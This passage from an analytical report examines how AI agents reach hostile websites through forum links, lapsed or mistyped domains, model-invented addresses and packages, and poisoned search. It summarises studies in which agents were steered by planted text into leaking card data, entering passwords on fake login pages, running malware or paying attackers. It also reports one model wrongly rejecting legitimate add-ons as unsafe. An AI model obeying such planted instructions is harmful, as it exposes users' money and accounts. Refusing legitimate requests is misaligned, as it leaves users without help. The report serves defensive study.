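The low rates for the most resistant models depend on what the agent is asked about. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend skills, which are add-ons that extend what an AI agent can do, for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They planted three sources that praised a skill that didn't exist.

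GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's product in 0.8% of the main attacks, but it recommended the fake skill in all ten cases and supplied the command to install it. In a wider test on three agent platforms, it accepted fake skills in 17 of 18 cases, and the larger GPT-5.5 did so in 16. An agent with permission to install software could install the recommended skill itself, exposing the user's computer to attack.

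Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of the fake skills, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases where the search results about OpenClaw were clean. In eight of those cases, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. When the researchers changed some of the tasks so that the agent would only read information, the false rejections stopped, but most answers were still not useful.

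GPT-5.4-mini searched very little in the main test, and Chen and colleagues think the GPT models were relying on knowledge from training. That works for questions about password managers or pensions, where the model has plenty of knowledge to weigh against an unfamiliar new product. It has much less about add-ons for recent software. An attacker's page also has the fewest competitors in search results when the subject is new or obscure. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore likely to fail on the same queries, and a hijack rate averaged over familiar subjects will underestimate the rate for the queries an attacker would choose.

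## Links from trusted pages to an attacker's site

Premise 4 is that agents reach unfamiliar sites mainly through search. The most obvious other route is a link on a page the agent already has open.

### How a link gets round ranking

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a good cheap tent. The agent searches and opens a thread on a well-known forum, where one reply links to a shop that opened last week. The shop would never have ranked in a search for cheap tents, but the agent can reach it in one click from a forum thread that did.

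The shop doesn't have to be in the search engine's index. A single link in a forum reply does little for a site's ranking, but it is enough to lead an agent that reads the thread to the site.

The tent example also shows that premise 4 is ambiguous. Search brought the agent to the forum, so a record of how tasks begin would count the visit to the shop as coming from search. But the search engine's ranking reflected only the forum's reputation, not the shop's. Premise 4 supports the argument only if it means that agents usually reach unfamiliar sites directly from search results.

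The reach rate through links is the share of tasks in which an agent sees a link to an attacker's page, multiplied by how often it follows the link. If an agent saw such a link in one task in 200 and followed it one time in ten (invented figures), it would reach the attacker's page in one task in 2,000. The experiments below provide some evidence about how often agents follow these links, but almost none about how often they see them.

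### Forum posts that send agents elsewhere

In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this route on two early commercial agents, Anthropic's Computer Use and MultiOn. The researchers, from Columbia University and the University of Maryland, made up a refrigerator, registered a domain for it, and built a product website with a credit card form. They then published Reddit posts that linked to the site. They chose an obscure product so that a search could find their posts and they wouldn't have to flood busy pages that real people use.

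In the trials the researchers counted, the agent started at the Reddit post. Computer Use followed the link and gave away private details such as the user's card number and address in all ten trials. In a second test, the linked site offered a file that the post described as a VPN program. The agent downloaded and ran it in all ten trials, although the researchers had deliberately made the site look suspicious. In a third test, after visiting the linked site, the agent emailed the user's parent from the user's account to ask for money or card details, again in all ten trials. MultiOn was vulnerable to several attacks in earlier, informal tests, but it went offline before the researchers could record success rates.

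When Li and colleagues gave Computer Use the address of the refrigerator site directly, the attack failed in all ten trials. They conclude that the attack depends on the trust agents place in established platforms. That may be right, but the Reddit post also told the agent to go to the site and complete the user's request there, and the agent didn't receive that instruction when given only the address. Testing the same post on an unknown site would have shown whether Reddit's name made the difference. Because the post included that instruction, the trials also can't show how often the agent would have followed an ordinary link.

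The test was also small. After ten successes in ten trials, the true success rate could still be about 70%, and all ten trials in the card test used the same post. Computer Use dates from 2024, so the result is now mainly historical.

The attacker could post on Reddit because anyone can, and the agent followed the post's instruction to visit the linked site. Li and colleagues point out that keeping the harmful instructions on that site makes the platform less likely to detect and ban the post.

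In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on agents running three other models from 2024 and 2025. MUZZLE is a program that looks for attacks automatically. It watches an agent do a harmless task in a sandbox of working web applications and identifies the parts of the page that matter most to the agent. It then plants hostile text there and revises it if the attack fails.

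In one test, an agent had to browse a forum and reply to posts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were reluctant to reveal the user's password when the planted text contained a direct request for it. MUZZLE instead presented the theft as a verification step the agent had to complete to finish its task, and sent the agent to a fake login page that the attacker hosted. The agent entered the user's name and password there.

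MUZZLE found a working version of this attack in four of five runs against GPT-4o, and in three of five against both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. Each run could try several versions, so these figures don't measure the chance that any one post would work. The agents had no dedicated defences against prompt injection. Current models would probably resist the attack better, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 seldom engaged with injected web content in the *ANGLER* tests.

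GPT-4o often abandoned other attacks partway through. In another test, it started to delete the user's account in all five runs but finished only once. With the fake login page, it finished all four attacks it started. Logging in is a normal part of many online tasks, which may be why the model didn't stop.

The attack worked best when the planted text was in a reply, because new posts on the busy forum soon dropped out of view and the agent never saw them. An attacker who avoids competing for search ranking may therefore still have to compete for visibility on the forum.

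### Links the task requires

Agents also click links because their task requires it, without any planted text telling them to. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case in its tests of five open-source browser agents, all running on GPT-4o. In the travel-planning scenario, the agent clicked "View Details" and landed on an intermediate page that was part of the attack and might ask for personal information or offer an unsafe download.

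Clicking the link was reasonable, because an agent can't plan a trip without looking at the details. Wu and colleagues assume that an attacker either runs the whole site or gets content onto an honest one through a compromised widget or an advertisement. In the second case, the initial security failure is the site's. The agent makes a mistake only if it then follows the instructions on the intermediate page.

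Across all 500 tasks, the attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average. That figure is weak evidence about links, because travel planning was only one of five scenarios. In the other four, the deceptive content was on the page or in the email the agent was already handling.

One of the researchers' smaller experiments suggests that agents are more likely to follow a link that looks like the next step in their task than one that leads away from it, though the experiment didn't test links. The researchers gave agents a registration form for a course and added an unsafe request at the end. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time when the form described the request as a further step in registering for that course, 55.0% when it gave no explanation, and 48.4% when it said the step was for a different course.

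Agents can also leave a site by accident. Wu and colleagues copied pages from 26 real websites to make 104 test pages, and found that one of the agents, Agent-E, sometimes went to unintended domains. They report this as 4.8% of its failures, but five out of 104 pages is also 4.8%, so the figure may refer to all its runs. Nobody had lured the agent away, so if it had reached a hostile site, its own error would have been the only cause.

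### Expired domains and abandoned subdomains

A link can start leading to an attacker's site even if nobody edits the page it is on. If the owner of a domain stops paying to renew it, someone else can register the domain, and every old link to it then leads to the new owner's site.

Even large companies forget to renew their domains. *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024) describes how Microsoft let its Passport domain lapse at the end of 1999. A vigilant user renewed it, and Microsoft paid the user back. Google's Argentine domain lapsed in April 2021, also without harm. But in 2020, attackers spread the Emotet malware through previously expired domains that were parked, meaning that someone had bought them only to resell. In 2021, hackers registered the abandoned domain of a defunct WordPress plugin and used it to inject malicious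 code.

*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a similar case involving an analytics service that closed in 2014. Someone later registered its domain and used it to send card-stealing code to more than 40 online shops, according to a 2022 report. The shops' pages had apparently kept requesting code from the domain for years after the service closed.

In the plugin and analytics cases, browsers loaded the code automatically, so nobody had to click a link. An agent that paid at one of those shops in a full browser could have exposed the user's card without leaving the shop, while a tool that only fetches a page's text would not have run the code. The cases are relevant to links because they show that attackers look for lapsed domains that other websites still refer to.

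When an agent follows an old link to an expired domain that an attacker has since registered, the site that kept the link has exposed the agent to the attacker, though a small site can hardly recheck all its links every week. The agent has little reason to be suspicious, because the link is on a respectable page and the domain used to belong to the right organisation.

Probably only a minority of malicious domains have inherited links. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined about 1.52 million malicious domains first seen between January and May 2026. It classed 89.3% as created by attackers and 10.7% as compromised, mainly because the latter were long established. A brand-new domain has no old links pointing to it, but some of the domains classed as attacker-created may have inherited links, because a lapsed domain can get a new registration date when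 an attacker buys it. More than 77% of the attack domains with registration records were registered in bulk, and the largest batch contained 2,168 domains registered on one day. Someone who buys that many domains at once probably doesn't choose each one for its old links.

Attackers can also take over part of a domain that its owner still pays for. A company might point a subdomain at storage space it rents from a cloud provider, then give up the space and forget to remove the pointer. If an attacker then rents the same space, the company's subdomain will show whatever the attacker puts there.

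*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) found that 98.51% of the domains with hijacked subdomains were more than a year old, and most were more than ten years old. Like hacked sites, these pages are not attacker-owned, and they benefit from the domain's standing with search engines and any links that already point to them. About 18% of the hijacked addresses had valid security certificates, so a browser would not have warned visitors to those addresses about the connection.

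### Links with mistakes in them

Web developers make typing errors too, and a mistyped link may point to a domain that nobody has ever registered. The link fails until someone buys that domain.

Saric and colleagues looked for such links in large crawls of the web for *Hyperlink Hijacking*, a 2024 paper whose abstract the security writer Schneier (2024) reproduces in *Exploiting Mistyped URLs*. They found active links to more than 572,000 dot-com domains that had never been registered. They trace these "phantom domains" to 17 common kinds of error. Anyone could register one for less than $20.

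To see whether anyone followed the links, the researchers registered 51 phantom domains and compared their traffic with that of a control domain. About 45 of the 51 (88%) received more visits than the control, some up to ten times as many.

The Conversation's *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, Saric's own account of the work, says the faulty links were on the websites of large companies, financial firms and governments, among others. Most were typing errors. Others came from website templates, whose developers had put in made-up addresses that buyers were supposed to replace but often didn't. Many sites can use the same template, so an attacker who registers one made-up domain might receive visitors from all of them.

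These links take the least effort for an attacker to get. The attacker doesn't have to write a post, get past a moderator or hack a site, because an established site has already published the link by mistake. The attacker can't choose where the mistakes are, but can look for them with the same free broken-link tools that site owners can use.

How much traffic the links bring is less clear. Ten times the traffic of a new domain that nobody links to could still be very little, and some of the visitors may have been crawlers. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that criminals would already have bought these domains if there were money in them. This is reasonable for human visitors, but an agent that can read its user's email or spend their money might be worth more to an attacker than a typical person who clicks a broken link.

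An agent that reads the page's code might notice the mistake, because it can see the misspelt address. An agent that works from screenshots sees only the link's text, which may be correct. Many of these phantom domains differ from a real name by a letter or two, which makes them lookalike domains.

### Redirects

Some links begin with a trusted site's name but lead to a different site. Many websites use redirect addresses to count clicks or to check links for safety. A redirect address contains the final destination, and the trusted site forwards the visitor there. If the site forwards visitors to any destination, an attacker can write a link that goes through it to an attacker-owned page.

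*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) explains that this deceives people because they judge a link mainly by the domain it starts with. The attacker can also encode the destination so that readers won't recognise it. The list covers email, but an agent could find the same link on a web page or in a document. Agents may be misled in the same way, since Song and colleagues found that a site's name affects which results agents choose. Software that checks only the first domain before opening a link would also let the agent through, but checking the final address could catch the redirect.

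Some trusted sites forward visitors to destinations they haven't approved, including an attacker's site. The attacker doesn't have to hack the trusted site or post anything on it, and someone who inspects its pages will find nothing wrong.

### Links in messages and documents

Users also give agents links, often ones that someone else chose. A user might paste in an email and ask the agent to sort out the problem it describes, or share a supplier's document and ask for a summary. If the sender is an attacker, they can include the address of a hostile page without needing it to rank in search results or be linked from an established site.

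When a link leads to an attacker's site, the user is responsible for the visit if they told the agent to open that link, and the agent is responsible if it was only asked for a summary and decided to open the link itself. Some tools treat both cases the same way. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, can open an address in an email the user has pasted in, even if the user didn't ask it to.

An agent should not assume that the user has checked a link. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), a study of how people process email, participants rarely hovered over a link to see its real destination. They did so only twice in phishing emails, and both times they reported the email as phishing. Most looked at the address only in the browser, after clicking, and many of them still fell for the attack.

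Tests on agents give conflicting results about links that come from the user. Computer Use resisted the refrigerator site in all ten trials when Li and colleagues supplied the address. Wu and colleagues also gave their agents the address of each test page, yet the attacks succeeded about two-thirds of the time. The agents and attacks differed, but the tasks may also explain part of the gap. Wu and colleagues asked their agents to do something on the page, such as fill in a survey or buy a computer, so a request for more information could look like part of the task. Their email scenario didn't test links in messages, because the hostile emails tried to get the agent to reply rather than open a page.

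## Mistyped, lookalike and invented addresses

An agent can also reach an attacker's site without following a search result or a link, by opening a wrong address that the attacker has registered. Search ranking offers no protection here because the agent doesn't run a search. If this happens often, it is evidence against premise 4, that agents reach unfamiliar sites mainly through search.

### Three kinds of error

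An address can be wrong because someone mistyped it, because they mistook one name for another, or because a model made it up.

If a user's request contains a mistyped address, the agent may open that address exactly as written. The model may well correct the name of a famous site, but it is probably less likely to notice a missing letter in the name of a small hotel.

An agent, like a person, can mistake one domain name for another. *ClaimMirage* (2026), a study of how language models judge domain names, separates typosquatting, which misspells a brand's name, from combosquatting, which combines the name with another word. If a company's real site were example.com, exmple.com would be typosquatting and example-login.com would be combosquatting. Because example-login.com contains no spelling mistake, an agent can reject it only if it knows or checks which domains the company uses.

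The third error occurs when a model doesn't remember an address and makes up a plausible one, which it may build from the company's name and a common word such as "login" or "business". People guess addresses too, but they usually know they are guessing. A model's guess looks just like an address it has remembered correctly, and an agent can open it at once.

### Domains that wait for typing errors

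The classic measurements of typosquatting use data from 2013. In *The Long "Taile" of Typosquatting Domain Names*, Szurdi, Kocso and colleagues (2014) searched all of the roughly 106 million .com domains for names one typing error away from a popular site, such as two swapped letters or a missing letter. They found about 4.7 million, but judged that only about half were true typo domains, because a resemblance can be a coincidence. That half includes names companies buy to protect themselves.

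Szurdi and colleagues also estimate that true typo domains make up 20% of all .com registrations. Their 4.7 million candidates are only about 4% of those registrations, so the 20% estimate presumably includes names that resemble less popular sites. Only 6.8% of the possible typo domains targeted the 10,000 most popular .com sites. Most of the typo domains showed advertisements, and fewer than 2% sent visitors on to the site they wanted.

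Agten, Joosen and colleagues (2015), in *Seven Months' Worth of Mistakes*, visited the typo domains of the 500 most popular sites every day from April to October 2013. They generated 28,179 possible names, about 56 per site, and 17,172 of these led to a working server at some point. They found at least one malicious typo domain for 477 of the 500 sites, but they counted domains that only showed advertisements or were for sale as malicious. The owners of only 156 sites had registered any typo domains defensively.

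Three of the 500 sites belonged to banks. They had 131 malicious typo domains between them, but Agten and colleagues saw no phishing pages (copies of the banks' sites that steal passwords). Typosquatters often changed what their domains showed, so phishing pages could have appeared at any time. One mistyping of YouTube's address led to a fake software update that 11 of 51 antivirus scanners flagged.

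For most people, the harm was small. Khan, Huo and colleagues calculated that a typical user lost 1.3 seconds more by landing on a typosquatting domain than by getting an error message. A page of advertisements would probably do little harm to an agent too, unless the owner added text meant for agents.

A more recent count suggests a larger share of lookalike domains are harmful. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found 13,857 lookalike domains registered in one month. They classed almost 19% as malicious and another 37% as high risk. But these figures cover only new registrations, so they can't show that typosquatting as a whole had become more dangerous since 2013.

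### Login addresses from memory

The best-known test of web addresses supplied by a model comes from Netcraft, a company that sells protection against phishing. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* describes how Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models where to log in for 50 brands. The questions were ordinary, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark and wanted the login website.

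The models gave 131 different hostnames. A hostname is the full name of a server, and one domain can have several. The 131 hostnames belonged to 97 domains:

| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or an owner who was not using it (unregistered, parked or inactive) | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated legitimate business | 5 | 5% |

Therefore, 34% of the domains did not belong to the brands. Netcraft also describes the 34% as a share of hostnames, and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (July 2025) repeats this, but the breakdown counts domains.

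Netcraft's breakdown counts each domain once, however often the models gave it, so it doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model answered a question 100 times, giving the right domain 90 times and ten different wrong ones once each, 10 of the 11 domains (91%) would be wrong but only 10% of the answers. Correct answers tend to repeat, so the share of wrong answers in Netcraft's test was probably below 34%.

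None of the wrong domains was a phishing site when Netcraft checked. An attacker could have registered the unregistered ones straight away but would have had to buy the parked ones from their owners. Netcraft reports worse results for regional banks and credit unions than for global brands, probably because they appear less often in the training data.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and there seems to be no published repetition of the test on 2026 models.

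### Domains that models invent

*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, is the closest thing to a larger repetition. It also used models from 2025, both small and cheap. The researchers wrote 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses from the answers.

Security systems flagged 13,229 of these addresses, or 0.6%, as malicious. Another 37% didn't work. When the researchers set the models to choose words with very little randomness, 35% still failed, so random variation can't explain most of the errors.

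These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace. A model that accepts that a public dashboard exists has to make up an address for it.

It is also unclear how many domains the models invented. Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy. But it classes only about 87,630 of the failed addresses as having an invented domain, and the rest as having an invented page or subdomain on a real domain. Since each address contains one domain, 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 domains. Unit 42 may have put some addresses in the wrong class.

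Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the invented names. On 8 March 2026, its models produced 13 addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled the postal marketplace's. An attacker registered that domain on 31 March and put up a phishing site. In another case, an attacker registered an invented domain 51 days after the models produced it, and used it to distribute a malicious Android app.

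Unit 42 doesn't show that the attackers got these names from a model, although it presents such cases as attackers exploiting the models' inventions. The attacker in the marketplace case built the phishing site with an AI coding assistant, but that doesn't establish who thought of the domain. In another case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Most of the published names join a brand to a word such as "login", "app" or "business", which is ordinary combosquatting. Attackers and models may arrive at the same obvious names independently. With so many names on the watch list, some matches would also occur by chance, and Unit 42 doesn't compare the listed names with similar names that the models never produced.

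An agent that opens the address faces the same risk wherever the attacker got it. If models and attackers both follow the usual patterns for naming company sites, an agent that guesses an address wrong can land on a phishing site built to fool people.

### Invented software packages

Researchers have studied invented names most thoroughly in software. Programmers install packages (ready-made pieces of code) by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish a malicious one under that name. This is usually called "slopsquatting", a term that Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, traces to a conversation he had in April 2025.

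In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names in all. According to Nesbitt, about 38% of these resembled the names of real packages, as typing errors often do.

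An invented package name, like the invented names that agents may search for, is useful to an attacker only if it recurs. If a name appears in 1% of answers to a question, an attacker who asks 300 times has about a 95% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.99^300). If 100,000 users then ask the same question, about 1,000 of them will get the attacker's package.

Many invented names recur. The software security company Socket describes a follow-up experiment in which the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented package names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases, the same invented name came back every time.

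A test from early 2024 suggests that such names can attract real traffic. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, although some may have come from automated systems that copy the whole registry.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the main experiment in April 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages these models mentioned did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. Small models can still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight small models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python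 packages they recommended.

All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach customers of several AI companies. Searching for such names at the scale of his study would cost about $1,160, and publishing a package is free.

Even so, within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented, or 1.1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

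Invented package names are most like invented web addresses in the programming language Go, where a package's name is often a web address. In *Secure or Suspect* (2025), more than half of the GitHub addresses that models gave for Go packages were invented. An attacker who creates the missing repository controls only a page on GitHub, not a domain. But models also invent whole domains when they write code that loads files from other sites, according to *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025). If a programmer publishes the code and an attacker registers the domain, the attacker can supply those files from then on.

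### What live search changes

A search tool reduces invented addresses because the model can copy an address from the results instead of recalling it. The search index won't contain a working page on a domain that nobody has registered. Spracklen and colleagues also report that their countermeasures against invented packages, which included retrieval, reduced the problem significantly.

This only helps if the agent searches, and the models that Amani and colleagues tested differed widely in how often they did. A model may supply a bank's login address from memory instead of looking it up.

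Search can still return lookalikes, because search engines can index them and attackers can fill them with the brand's own words. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login address, the top link was a fake Wells Fargo page on Google's free website service, listed above the real site. Netcraft blames AI rather than manipulated search rankings, but one example isn't enough to establish why the page came first.

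Models seem better at rejecting a fake site when they also have the real one. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake site for the cryptocurrency service DeBank, built to rank in searches. None of 26 models accepted it when they also had the official site. A search will usually return the official site of a well-known brand but may miss that of a small credit union, and models also seem less reliable at producing the correct addresses of such small institutions.

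Checking that an address exists does not protect an agent once an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues make this point about software packages, and it applies equally to domains. Searching for the invented name may not help either, since the attacker's page might be the only result.

A model can also accurately repeat a hostile address. Netcraft found a fake programming service that imitated the Solana blockchain's name and sent users' payments to the attacker. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. At least five people had copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. This doesn't prove that an assistant recommended the service, but one that did would have been repeating what it had read.

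The reach rate through invented addresses is the product of three rates: how often the agent opens an address from memory during a task, how often it gets the domain wrong, and how often an attacker owns the wrong domain. If an agent opens an address from memory in one task in 20, gets the domain wrong one time in 50, and attackers own 1% of the wrong domains (roughly the share of invented package names that anyone registered), it would reach an attacker's site in one task in 100,000. The true figure could be higher, because attackers would register the domains that agents invent most often.

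Invented addresses therefore seem to threaten Premise 4 less than links do. An agent can follow a link to an attacker's site without getting the address wrong, but an invented address is dangerous only if an attacker has registered that name. The risk from invented addresses is probably greatest for coding agents, which often have to supply package names and web addresses and may install or run what they find.

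## How often an ordinary task meets a hostile website

The published evidence covers three quantities that are easy to confuse: how many attack pages exist, how often agents reach them, and how often they do harm. One page that ranked first in searches for a popular download could reach thousands of agents in a day, which is more than a million pages would reach if no search returned them and no site linked to them.

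Most of the recent evidence is about how many hostile pages exist. A security company can count those by scanning the web, but it can't see which pages other people's agents have read.

### Two campaigns written for agents

In mid-2026, the security company Zscaler described two campaigns that combined prompt injection with search poisoning. These are the clearest examples of attacker-owned pages written for agents.

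In the first campaign, an attacker disguised a website as the documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker filled the page's code with phrases that programmers might search for when an installation fails, and used text hidden from human visitors to tell any AI reading the page that a certain error meant the user had to buy a $3 developer licence. The attacker repeated the offer in the page's structured data, the labelled information that helps search engines interpret a page. An agent could pay by card through Stripe, a legitimate payment service, or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. Paying in ether produced a fake licence key. People who opened the site in an ordinary browser saw the same payment options, so the attacker was also targeting human programmers.

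Zscaler reports that search poisoning moved the site to the top of the results, and says an agent might find it by searching for the library's name. The attacker seems to have invented the library, so few other pages would compete for that name. This makes the campaign weak evidence that a new site can rank for a real programming problem. Zscaler gives no rankings for the broader searches about failed installations.

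Agents could also have reached the site through a link. The attacker had ten repositories on GitHub, each linking to a different website of this kind. Their names suggest jobs people might give an agent, such as booking a restaurant table, watching for new trainers to go on sale or applying for a visa.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments, on a domain ending in ".auction". The attacker put search terms such as "DeBank Login" in the page's title and named the real DeBank site as the publisher in the structured data. The attacker also hid text on the site instructing AI systems to treat it as the official one, rank it first for several DeBank searches, and avoid the word "auction". This attacker apparently wanted agents to recommend the site to their users.

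To test the payment scam, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, with no spending limit but no real money, and ran it on 26 models. Four of them paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models from 2024. That is 15% of the models, but not necessarily 15% of visits, because a model that paid once might refuse on another run. The test also exposed the agents to the attacker's page on purpose, so it measures how many models were hijacked there, not how often an ordinary task would lead to such a page.

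In its test of the fake DeBank site, Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which addresses they trusted. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it saw other web sources but not the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw only that site. No model accepted the fake site when the official site was also shown.

Being able to compare an imitation with the real site may help a model only if its training data included the brand. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, created an official website for an invented subject. About three weeks later, they put up an imitation that claimed to be the official site and called the original untrustworthy. They then tested Perplexity with eight models, and all eight identified the imitation as the official site and warned users about the original. Those models are now old, but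 a newer model's training data wouldn't include an invented name either.

### Whether anyone has been caught

No agent is known to have paid for the fake licence. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the same wallet in earlier scams. Some agents could have paid by card through Stripe. Those payments don't appear in a public record as cryptocurrency payments do, and a user might not notice a $3 charge.

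The closest thing to a documented victim is a human developer who, according to Luo and colleagues, lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code that ChatGPT Search had produced. The code sent his private key to a fake website for the Solana blockchain, and thieves emptied his account within half an hour. An agent with permission to run code could have made the same mistake on its own.

The lack of known victims is only modest evidence that harm is rare. Nobody collects such cases systematically, and a user who follows a bad recommendation may never learn where it came from. But large thefts would be easier to notice, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise them. If hostile websites had often used agents to empty accounts by mid-2026, someone would probably have reported it.

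### What scans of the web have found

Researchers at Google looked for prompt injection in Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion web pages. They searched for typical phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. They then used Gemini to check whether the text was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Many of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection that quote the phrases used in attacks.

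Most of the real injections were mild. Some site owners told AI systems to write in a silly tone, and others asked them to add context to summaries. Some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other owners tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files, but these looked mostly like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

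The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many pages the category contained, so the increase could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The snapshots also vary in size, and it is unclear whether the 32% figure is adjusted for that.

A scan like this can easily miss a careful attacker. The archive leaves out most social media and any site that disallows crawlers, and an attacker can use cloaking to show the crawler a harmless page. Searching for typical phrases also misses pages that mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Such pages worked far better than hidden instructions in the product endorsement tests.

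*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports about 15,300 confirmed injections among 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, or one for every 78,000 addresses. A small set of templates accounts for 95% of the injections. The paper treats them as part of a broader change in how websites respond to AI agents, which suggests that many owners wanted to control or deter agents rather than rob the agents' users.

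Two security companies have published individual cases instead. Palo Alto Networks describes 12 in detail. In six of them, the site's owner seems to want money or customers. One site claims to be a betting company's official site, one pushes agents to buy a subscription, one asks for a donation, one tries to sell running shoes, one tells AI systems to write only positive reviews of a spa, and one tells agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Some of these six may still belong to ordinary site owners rather than attackers. The other six cases include a blog post that asks for the word "cabbage" five million times and a personal site that tells AI recruiters its owner is extremely qualified.

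Palo Alto Networks ranks the cases by how much damage the text would do if an agent obeyed it, so the most severe category includes some crude commands, such as one on a page whose owner apparently wanted to stop AI systems from copying it. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of the company's detections and unauthorised payments 6.2%, but we can't convert these percentages into page counts without the total.

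The most elaborate page in the same report advertised "military" glasses at a fake discount. It contained 24 injections meant to make an automated advertisement checker approve it. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed success against a checker in real use. The case also has little to do with ordinary tasks, because a checker's job is to inspect the pages advertisers send it.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. Only two contain requests for money. The owner of a third page asks AI systems for a secret key, which Sewani classes as attempted theft, but also tells them not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The owner may just have wanted to stop contestants from using AI to cheat.

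Sewani argues that the same templates on several domains suggest organised tools, but the site owners could also have copied a joke or trick from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The ten linked websites that Zscaler later described more closely resemble such a campaign.

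We can't add up the companies' counts, because they found some of the same sites. The page asking for $5,000 is on both Palo Alto Networks' list and Forcepoint's, and the running-shoe shop is one of the ten sites that Zscaler linked to the fake Python library. The overlap may mean that few such pages existed, but companies that search for similar phrases also tend to find the same pages and miss the same ones.

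### How often AI search engines show malicious sites

Researchers have to look at search results to find out how often agents receive hostile pages. Two studies checked which known malicious sites appeared in AI search engines. Both relied mainly on security databases, which cover phishing, malware and other harms to people. Neither study looked specifically for prompt injection.

The study by Luo and colleagues, published in February 2025, is now dated, but it is one of the few to record sites that AI search engines retrieved without citing. The researchers collected 325 malicious websites from three security databases. They left out pages that hackers had added to harmless domains, so most of the 325 were probably attacker-owned. They chose 100 at random and had GPT-4o reduce each to five keywords, then turn those keywords into an everyday question. They entered both the keywords and the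 questions into seven AI search engines.

The table shows how many of the 100 questions led to a malicious site.

| Search engine | Malicious site appeared anywhere | Malicious site cited without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 64 | 44 |
| Kimi | 60 | 40 |
| TextCortex | 44 | 29 |
| Perplexity Pro | 41 | 18 |
| Doubao | 41 | 18 |
| ChatGPT Search | 40 | 5 |
| Copilot | 17 | 11 |

Copilot's first figure is too low to compare with the others, because it didn't list the pages it had read but not cited.

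Luo and colleagues conclude that everyday questions are generally safer than lists of keywords. That was true of ChatGPT Search, where citations without a warning fell from 12 with keywords to 5 with questions. But the total across all seven engines hardly changed, from 169 of 700 responses to 165, because it rose on Grok, Doubao and Kimi.

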